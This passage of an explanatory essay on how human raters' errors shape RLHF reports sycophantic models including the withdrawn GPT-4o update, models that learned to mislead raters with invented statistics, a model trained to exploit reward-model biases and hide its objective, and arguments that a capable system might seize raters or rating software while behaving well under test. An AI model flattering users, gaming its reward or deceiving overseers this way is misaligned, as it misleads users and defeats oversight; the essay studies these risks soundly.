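These ratings are not straightforward mistakes, because whether a four-day week should become standard has no agreed answer, and people may have correctly noticed that the objective version was less pleasant. The sycophantic versions also scored no better than the baseline, so participants seem to have disliked disagreement more than they enjoyed extra praise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* found that one component of sycophancy, excitement, was associated with positive impressions, while another,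 obsequiousness, was not, which is another reason more flattery need not raise approval. A developer who chose among the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

### Flaws that raters miss

Raters can also overlook a serious flaw when nobody has tried to flatter or impress them. Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks with known answers, before any reinforcement learning. In the first, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, read a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it. Both groups earned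 more for correct decisions.

The raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers in one set of reading questions and 46.7% in another, only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options. They also accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, which can easily miss a program that fails only on unusual inputs.

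These are false-positive rates, and false positives caused the most harm in the experiments with faulty verifiers. The rates don't apply directly to every rating task, because raters with more time would probably catch more errors, and raters of ordinary chat answers may spend far less than three minutes on each.

### An audit of a preference dataset

The studies above each looked for a particular error. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead re-read a sample of HH-RLHF to find out why its labels were unreliable. Some labels were plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user agreed that board games were a good idea for a date and asked for other activities, but the original rater chose an answer that offered more board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

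The researchers found five other causes besides such mistakes. Some questions were subjective and gave too little context, such as requests for travel tips that didn't describe the traveller. Raters also used different criteria, or applied the same criteria with different strictness. In other pairs, both answers gave harmful advice, or both were wrong or irrelevant.

Among pairs on which the researchers' annotators tended to disagree, 28% involved subjective questions, 29% different criteria and 37% different levels of strictness. Plain mistakes can therefore explain very little of this disagreement, most of which comes from differences in values and standards that more careful rating would not remove. Among pairs in which the annotators thought both answers were bad, harmful advice accounted for 39%, misinformation or irrelevance for 36% and different criteria for 25%. The original raters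 could not reject both answers, so they had to pick a winner, sometimes based on a trivial detail.

When raters must choose between two bad answers, their errors are random if they pick arbitrarily but systematic if they tend to pick the more fluent or confident one. These systematic errors give the reward model more examples that favor style over substance. A "both are bad" button would help with these pairs, but not with errors that all raters share, which an audit of disagreements is also unlikely to find. The percentages come from two selected groups of pairs, so they don't estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are unreliable.

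### Biases that persist in reward models

Developers have known about several of these biases for years and have tried to remove them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well those efforts had worked in five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa.

Their test for length bias keeps correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem, they produced a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The two shorter answers each averaged between 170 and 185 words, and the padded one averaged 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

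None of the five models passed. The older model had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were of normal length, but chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models were biased toward shorter answers and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

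The bias towards confident wording was more uniform. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, although the warning would serve a user better. Hosking and colleagues found a similar bias in people, but Fein and colleagues did not test human raters, so the reward models may have acquired some of the bias from sources other than human ratings.

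To correct these biases, the researchers compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading an answer) for answers with and without a feature. The average difference gives a direction $\mathbf p$ in the space of activations, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation $\mathbf h$ before the model computed its score:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

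The correction reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues suggest that it depends on context in a way that no single direction captures, which is plausible, since the same words of agreement can be right or wrong depending on the conversation.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model's accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused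 both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that penalising length shifts training towards other features that the reward model scores highly. The penalty may also remove some hedges directly, because hedges take up words, but that alone would not make the model less accurate. In either case, checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would have missed the problem, which appeared only in what the trained model wrote. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

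### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The robot hand in the 2017 experiment described earlier learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Wen and colleagues asked whether something similar happens to language models. They trained one model on the reading task and another on the programming task, then repeated the human tests described above. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

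| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. On reading questions, the raters went from slightly better than guessing to clearly worse at recognizing wrong answers. Adding more raters and taking a majority vote would then make the verdict worse. If each rater independently had a 70.2% chance of accepting any wrong answer, a majority of nine would accept about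 90% of wrong answers, compared with about 42% at the earlier rate.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the rise in false positives. They compared false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters didn't know which version had produced an answer, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise.

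Training also changed the models' wrong answers. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that raters found persuasive, and it argued more consistently for the wrong option. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. Some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote.

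The experiment was meant to show what ordinary RLHF does without any intention to deceive, but that claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded good. The model in training received just the first 482 tokens of the passage, which the critics estimated was too little to settle the question in more than 85% of cases. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has no way to learn to answer correctly. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

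They then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced the old model with a newer Llama model, and required the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done with the original code. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or instructions also mattered.

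The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because raters with little time cannot check a long passage and a reward model without the passage was meant to imitate them. It added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that it had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. The first point has some force but is overstated, because the raters in the study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model had no access to it.

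Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two experiments, including the one behind the 24.1-point figure. They found the same missing passage in that experiment, so its result is open to the same objection. The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code.

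The re-examination does not change the baseline measurements, in which people given a few minutes accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. The finding that the trained models' wrong answers fooled people more often also holds, because real raters judged those answers and the bugs affect only how the models learned to write them. Together these results show that training with a reward that cannot detect errors can produce wrong answers that people also fail to detect. They don't show that RLHF does this when the reward model and the system both have the information they need, and the reported increases are a poor guide to the size of the effect in normal practice. The critics accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they regard it as proven in practice for systems trained on user feedback.

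### Sycophancy in trained models and the GPT-4o update

Evidence on whether training increases sycophancy is mixed. Sharma and colleagues studied the preference model (also called a reward model) behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on human and AI judgments. On the misconceptions described above, it scored the persuasive false reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

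When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the system became less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, some forms of sycophancy increased, such as praise for work that the user claimed to like. The preference model rewarded many things besides agreement, and its net effect depended on the task and the method. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers think that earlier stages of training contribute to it.

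Sycophancy also has causes that operate after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a matching profile of the user appeared just before the question. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore not enough to show that its raters were to blame.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

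The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real failure. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

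OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it depended partly on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to training. If users liked being agreed with, a more agreeable model would have scored higher in both. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

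Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague warning from a few specialists against positive figures from many users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

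## Whether a model learns the raters' errors

Most of the rater errors measured so far seem to cause only nuisances, such as flattering chatbots or overconfident answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that they would be fatal in a sufficiently capable system. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he writes that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". On his account, the theory that best predicts the ratings also predicts the mistakes, so a system that learns faithfully from the ratings learns a distorted account of what people want. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised what it had learned would kill the raters.

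The full argument needs four steps:

1. Raters err in predictable ways.
2. The best predictor of their ratings reproduces those errors.
3. Training finds that predictor and produces a system that acts on it.
4. Strong optimisation of the predicted ratings leads to disaster.

Item 20 of Yudkowsky's list describes what would happen if a system learned and maximised the ratings perfectly, but he does not claim that training would produce such a system. In item 16 he argues that training on an exact measure of success does not make a system pursue that measure. His evidence is evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making it their explicit goal. By the same reasoning, a system trained on ratings might end up pursuing something that is neither high ratings nor what people want. He finds that no more reassuring, but it means that the claim that training produces a system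 that maximises ratings needs separate evidence.

### What the best predictor of ratings contains

The best-supported step is that raters err predictably, although many of the measured biases are small and some differ between groups of raters.

The claim about the best predictor is a matter of arithmetic. In the notation used earlier, a score $s(x)$ is the sum of the rating target $t(x)$, the systematic error $b(x)$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If a model predicts the score $g(x)$, its expected squared error is

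$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\big(t(x)+b(x)-g(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2$$

The expected squared error is smallest when $g(x)=t(x)+b(x)$, so the best predictor includes the systematic error but not the random error. Suppose the persuasive answer deserves a 4 but gets a 7 on average, with $\sigma=2$. A prediction of 7 has an expected squared error of 4. A prediction of 4, the true value, has an expected squared error of 13, so training penalises the correct prediction more heavily.

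A real model also needs enough data to find the pattern. Suppose that raters give 1,000 verdicts of right or wrong and make 50 mistakes, all on one recognisable kind of answer. Someone who knows the truth but treats the mistakes as random needs about 0.286 bits per verdict to record what the raters said, because that is the entropy of a 5% chance:

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.286$$

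Someone who knows both the correct answers and the pattern in the raters' errors needs no further information to reconstruct the verdicts. Knowing the pattern saves 286 bits over 1,000 verdicts, or about 36 characters of text. Over 100,000 verdicts it saves about 3,600 characters, enough for a page describing the raters' habits. A learner that prefers the shortest overall account of its data will therefore learn any pattern whose description is shorter than the saving. If the mistakes were random, studying the raters would save nothing. Neural networks do not follow this rule exactly, but it shows why errors with a short description are the ones to worry about.

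### Predicting the rater or reasoning as the rater does

In 2015, Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, described two ways a system can match its raters. A system that learns to label videos from human labels, for example, may learn to predict which label a person would assign, which is reasoning about the rater. Or it may learn to connect videos with descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does, which is reasoning as the rater does.

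On ordinary videos, a system that predicts people and a system that reasons as people do give the same labels. Given an image that shows only the sentence "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", the first will answer "apple" if it expects the labeller to take the money, while the second will classify the image as a written offer. If someone searched hard enough for the input most certain to get the label "apple" from the first system, they would find bribes and threats rather than pictures of apples.

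Ordinary labels do not distinguish between the two, so the outcome depends on which solutions the training process favours. Christiano suggested that a search for simple programs would tend to find the predictor of people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the system that labels videos directly. One reason is that a short program can run for long enough to simulate a person, whereas a circuit has to contain every step of the computation. A circuit that simulates a person labelling a video must therefore contain the steps for labelling and many others.

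The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, developed the problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The developers train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for cases they understand.

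The developers hope for a reporter that translates the system's own knowledge into words. They may instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

When all the training answers are correct, the two reporters do equally well in training. When people make even a few systematic mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces those mistakes while the translator is penalized for answering correctly. Careful labelling can remove this advantage but does not by itself give the translator one. The report examines whether a human simulator could conceivably win under each training method it covers. This is a worst-case analysis, so it gives little evidence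 of how often a human simulator would win.

Many machine-learning researchers expect training to produce a model that reports honestly rather than one that predicts what a person would say, because answering as well as possible seems a simpler rule. A discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* treats this hope as more plausible for some kinds of report than for decisions. A model that learned on easy cases to translate its internal vocabulary into ordinary language might still translate correctly on hard ones, even if its decisions were no longer good. Developers could then use the translated facts to supervise its decisions.

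### Whether small errors stay small

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Tyre argues that a system might do little damage even if it learned all of its raters' errors. He reasons that people would lose something of value in the places where the reward model is wrong, but asks why a model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

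Wentworth agrees that an approximate reward is good enough if it is approximately right everywhere. For example, if every rating is within 1 point of the true value, the highest-rated option is at most 2 points worse than the best one, no matter how thorough the search.

He worries that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. Suppose that one output in a million is worthless but gets a perfect score. A system that picks the best of 32 random outputs has about one chance in 31,000 of finding one. A system that searches ten million outputs will almost certainly find one and choose it. The raters' error is the same in both cases, and only the amount of optimisation differs.

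In one of his first examples, Wentworth estimates that queues take up 95% of his time at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it, so a rating he gave afterwards would give the queues too little weight. A reader of the dialogue added a case in which the error would matter more. The reader expects that most people, if asked for the highest cost society should bear to save one child with leukaemia, would say there is no limit. That answer is harmless in a survey, but it would be harmful as an instruction to a system that controls a budget.

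Tyre wasn't convinced that the trouble always comes from extreme cases. When he was 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards light, quick books. The measure seemed to him merely imperfect, yet he lost much of what he wanted from reading by pursuing it. Wentworth did not reply to this example directly, but it arguably fits his account, since a page count greatly overrates light books in particular and ranks them highest.

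Another reader, who had helped to prove theorems on the subject, objected that extreme selection does not always destroy value. Suppose a score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, the highest scores will mostly belong to options of very high value. A critic replied that the errors in a badly specified measure are unlikely to be independent of what people value, and the reader conceded that the independence assumption was the weakest part of the result. That assumption is a poor fit for errors that raters make because an answer is persuasive or flattering.

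Strong optimisation therefore leads to disaster only if the ratings contain large errors that a system can reach. The human studies described earlier found large errors on some tasks, but none that would threaten anyone's life. The catastrophic cases are extrapolations to systems with far more options than today's.

### Why a model might pursue the ratings themselves

Tyre next suggested supplying more examples. A trillion descriptions of happy and unhappy people might specify the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. He would not mind if the resulting system preferred computer emulations of people to biological ones, but he hoped that enough examples would stop it from filling the world with figures that acted as if they were having fun but weren't conscious, which would horrify him.

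Wentworth thinks a system that aimed at the human concept of happiness might turn out all right. He also expects capable systems to form this concept, even without labelled examples, because it is useful for understanding the world. But he doubts that training on ratings would make it the system's goal. Whenever ratings and happiness differ during training, a system that aims at high ratings earns more reward than one that aims at happiness. He therefore expects training to produce a system that pursues its own concept of the rating process. He adds that item 20 does not establish this, since item 20 could be true even if training on labelled examples of happy people worked.

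How such a system behaves would depend on how it represents the rating process. If its goal refers to the raters, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them. If its goal refers to the software that records the ratings, it might take over the software and fill the database with approvals.

Tyre replied that training would penalise this kind of behaviour. Suppose developers run the system in a simulation, where it seizes the simulated raters, and the real raters mark it down severely. Wentworth answered that a system with an accurate picture of its training would learn only that seizing simulated raters lowers the real ratings. Outside the simulation, seizing the real raters would raise those ratings. The system would behave well in the test and disastrously afterwards while pursuing the same goal, without any plan to deceive the developers.

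Tyre's stronger reply was that a system knows little about its raters early in training, so reward strengthens simpler tendencies, such as not hurting people, and some of these may last. But they would have to generalise by the right amount. A system that learned only to avoid stabbing people with pine-handled knives might still stab someone with a birch-handled one. If the system generalised as far as the process behind all the ratings, it would again be pursuing ratings. Tyre could not show that generalisation would stop between these two points.

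Wentworth argued that a generally intelligent system works mainly by modelling the world and searching for plans, which leaves less room for fixed tendencies of this kind. He granted that the balance depends on how AI develops. Tyre said that GPT-4, then a leading model, seemed quite general, though he guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. By the end he accepted Wentworth's argument as a good guess about superintelligence, but thought such systems would probably be strange in ways nobody had predicted.

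They agreed that if raters knew everything, training would no longer favour ratings over happiness. But it would not favour happiness either, so a system could still learn the wrong goal. Similarly, when all the training answers are correct, the human simulator and the translator do equally well in training.

### Pretraining and limited optimisation

In a later exchange with Wentworth, the writer Zack Davis argued that language models may avoid much of this problem. The two men argued largely through two fictional characters, the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Wentworth warned that he would not necessarily say all of Doomimir's lines himself, and the characters' arguments below should not be taken as either man's settled opinion.

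Simplicia contrasts language models with the robot hand, which learned entirely from reward. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and RLHF then adjusts it a little, with a penalty for changing it too much. She concedes that GPT-4 can list bribery as a way to get better labels, but attributes this to the many discussions of bribery on the internet. In her view, this doesn't show that the model chooses its answers by predicting which will earn the highest rating. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more like whatever earned reward in the past. She compares this to heroin, which she avoids because she knows that taking it would make her want more.

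Doomimir replies that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit, because a model trained on internet text can easily learn what people fall for. He says the model doesn't offer bribes because raters know it can neither pay nor hurt them, so tricks work better. Wentworth gave Doomimir a story from Wentworth's own time in the Boy Scouts, about an exercise in which each participant had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a real dollar, and Wentworth succeeded by making his partner think the exercise had ended.

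Another argument for Doomimir's side is that the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't ensure safety. Web text contains many threats and promises, so a model could make them while staying close to the original.

Simplicia also appeals to an experiment with AI-written summaries by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). As the researchers weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, so moderate optimisation helped and people noticed when it went too far. Doomimir objects that the summaries were also judged by people's preferences, so the experiment could not reveal summaries that people were wrong to prefer. He most fears failures that nobody notices, because developers can't fix a problem by trial and error if the trials appear to succeed. Examples include a falsehood that both raters and developers believe, or detailed citations that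 nobody has time to check.

The experiments described earlier partly support both characters. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any output that contained "python", a model that never wrote the word never learned to exploit the rule. This fits Simplicia's view that reward strengthens only what a system already does. But a large batch of answers will contain some that are flattering or unusually confident by chance, and reward can strengthen these even if the model has no information about its raters and no plan to manipulate them. Limiting optimisation therefore protects better against elaborate schemes than against ordinary rating errors.

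### Strong students and weak supervisors

Doomimir's objection calls for experiments in which the researchers have better labels than the model in training. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran such experiments in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for human raters, and the large one for a future system more capable than its raters. Because the researchers had the correct answers, they could measure how far the student surpassed its supervisor:

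$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's raised this to nearly 80%. A student can therefore learn more than its supervisor's mistakes. But ordinary training recovered the least when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, only about a tenth of the gap, and this was the task closest to RLHF.

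Wentworth, writing in his own voice, used the paper's charts to roughly estimate how many of the supervisor's errors the student had copied. On the language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student disagreed with it on about 10% of those items, or $0.1\times60\%=6\%$ of all items. When the supervisor was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, so copied errors accounted for $0.7\times40\%=28\%$ of all items. He concluded that copied errors were the main limit on the student's accuracy.

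A critic pointed out that some of the 28 points come from questions that are hard for both models, not from copied errors. If a student trained on correct labels would still have missed 30% of the items that the supervisor got wrong, 12 of the 28 points would not be due to the supervisor. In the charts, students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors as the difference in computing power between them grew. A simple reading of item 20 would suggest the opposite, since a more capable student should be better at predicting its supervisor.

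An appendix to the paper supports Wentworth's view, since the strong model copied the supervisor's errors heavily when they were easy to predict. Both findings make sense if a small model's ordinary mistakes form no pattern simple enough to learn. Some human errors are like this too, but the biases towards confidence and agreement are simple patterns.

Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, later distinguished two problems that the experiments had combined. In the first, developers have labels that are certainly correct, but only for easy cases, and need the model to extend them to hard ones. In the second, developers have ordinary human labels, which are more often right on easy cases than on hard ones, and don't know which labels are wrong. Gao thought the first problem accounted for most of the difficulty. If so, a developer who paid for 10,000 carefully verified labels would remove the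 incentive to copy raters' mistakes but still wouldn't know what the model had learned instead.

Researchers trained LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, to judge responses to Python programming instructions. It then seemed to generalise very well, judging responses to US history questions with 84% accuracy. On specially written examples, however, such models often preferred responses that resembled internet text, with its human biases and motives, to responses that followed the instructions.

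Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student inherits in a simplified setting. In their main case, the student can learn any weighted combination of a fixed set of features, and training minimises squared error. The supervisor's error then has a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it cannot. If $A$ is the squared error that would remain after training on perfect labels, the two squared errors are

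$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

The student learns the errors in $e_{\parallel}$ and filters out those in $e_{\perp}$. It beats the supervisor if the squared error it filters out exceeds $A$. Suppose the supervisor's squared error of 5 consists of 4 from one source and 1 from another, and $A$ is 2. A student that can represent only the smaller source has a squared error of 1 + 2 = 3, while one that can represent only the larger source has 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai use an example with the same totals to show that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how well its students will do.

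If a student can represent everything, both $e_{\perp}$ and $A$ in the formula are zero, and the student copies its supervisor exactly. A large language model can represent length or a confident tone, so the formula implies that it would learn rating errors tied to either. But Li and Cai's theory does not cover fine-tuning a whole neural network. Burns and colleagues did this, and their larger students copied fewer errors.

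Comparing several supervisors does not reveal the errors they share, because those errors cancel out when one set of labels is subtracted from another. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the truth differs. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a higher squared error than that supervisor (4.25 compared with 3.25). In the other, the student's error is lower (8.25 compared with 11.25). No amount of unlabelled data can show which world the developer is in, so the developer needs some correct labels. The number needed to choose between supervisors depends on what their labels leave unresolved, not on how many features the student has.

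### A model trained to exploit its scorer

None of these students had information about its supervisor's mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model such information and trained it to exploit the mistakes. They further trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described 52 fictional biases in the reward models used for RLHF. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

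The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with those 47 biases. They held out the other five. The model would be expected to exploit those five only if it had learned to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

The model did show the held-out biases. For each bias, the researchers measured how often the model exploited it when it had the opportunity, for example how many of its recipes included chocolate. Reading the documents barely changed these rates. They rose substantially during the later training, both for the 47 biases and for the held-out ones, even though that training did not reward the held-out ones. One held-out behaviour was ending a poem with a stanza about the poem itself.

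In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. It then answered a question about a different article. The trained model tended to work the new bias into its answer, and did so more often when the article attributed the bias to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. General suggestibility therefore does not explain the result. The effect was much weaker when the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, so the model's information about its scorer contributed to the effect.

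*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The model again learned to exploit held-out biases. It did not generalise to them when the researchers trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones. Comparisons may help the model generalise because they isolate what the high-scoring answers have in common, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

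These experiments show that a language model can go from exploiting some of a scorer's errors to exploiting others it has only read about. This is the reasoning about the rater that Christiano described, and Wentworth expects it from more capable systems. The experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF produces it, because the documents named the biases, the researchers used special prompts to obtain the training answers that exploited them, and the scorer was a reward model, not a person. The setting is less artificial in that real research on raters' biases is publicly available, so future models may learn about them from ordinary training text.

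Such a tendency could be hard to detect. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to investigate its behaviour. The three teams with access to the training data found the invented documents and worked out the cause. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, had not found the cause after more than 70 researcher-hours and had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues caution that some of the successful methods may work less well when a model's knowledge comes from scattered sources instead of a few explicit documents.

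## When ratings are extended beyond the cases they were checked on

A company can measure its raters' average error by comparing a sample of their judgments with the truth, but the result describes only the cases it checked, called the reference distribution. Training then changes what the system writes. If the company keeps relying on the same ratings, or on a reward model fitted to them, it is extrapolating, and the measured average error may no longer apply.

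This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is too vague to predict when ratings will fail or how badly, but the training objective in RLHF is explicit enough to calculate the damage in simple cases.

### How training multiplies a rare error

For a single prompt, the training objective given earlier is

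$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both sums fit inside one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper policy:

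$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which confirms the solution stated earlier. Gans (2026) gets the same result with Lagrange multipliers in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

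For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose that 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs are sound and the other 0.1% are persuasive falsehoods. Raters correctly give the sound outputs a 1, but they give the falsehoods, which are worth 0, a 5. The average rating error is $0.001\times5=0.005$, which most developers would consider excellent. If the reward model predicts the ratings perfectly, training multiplies the odds of a falsehood by $e^{4/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta=2$, 55 at $\beta=1$ and 3,000 at $\beta=0.5$.

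| Policy | Falsehoods among outputs | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
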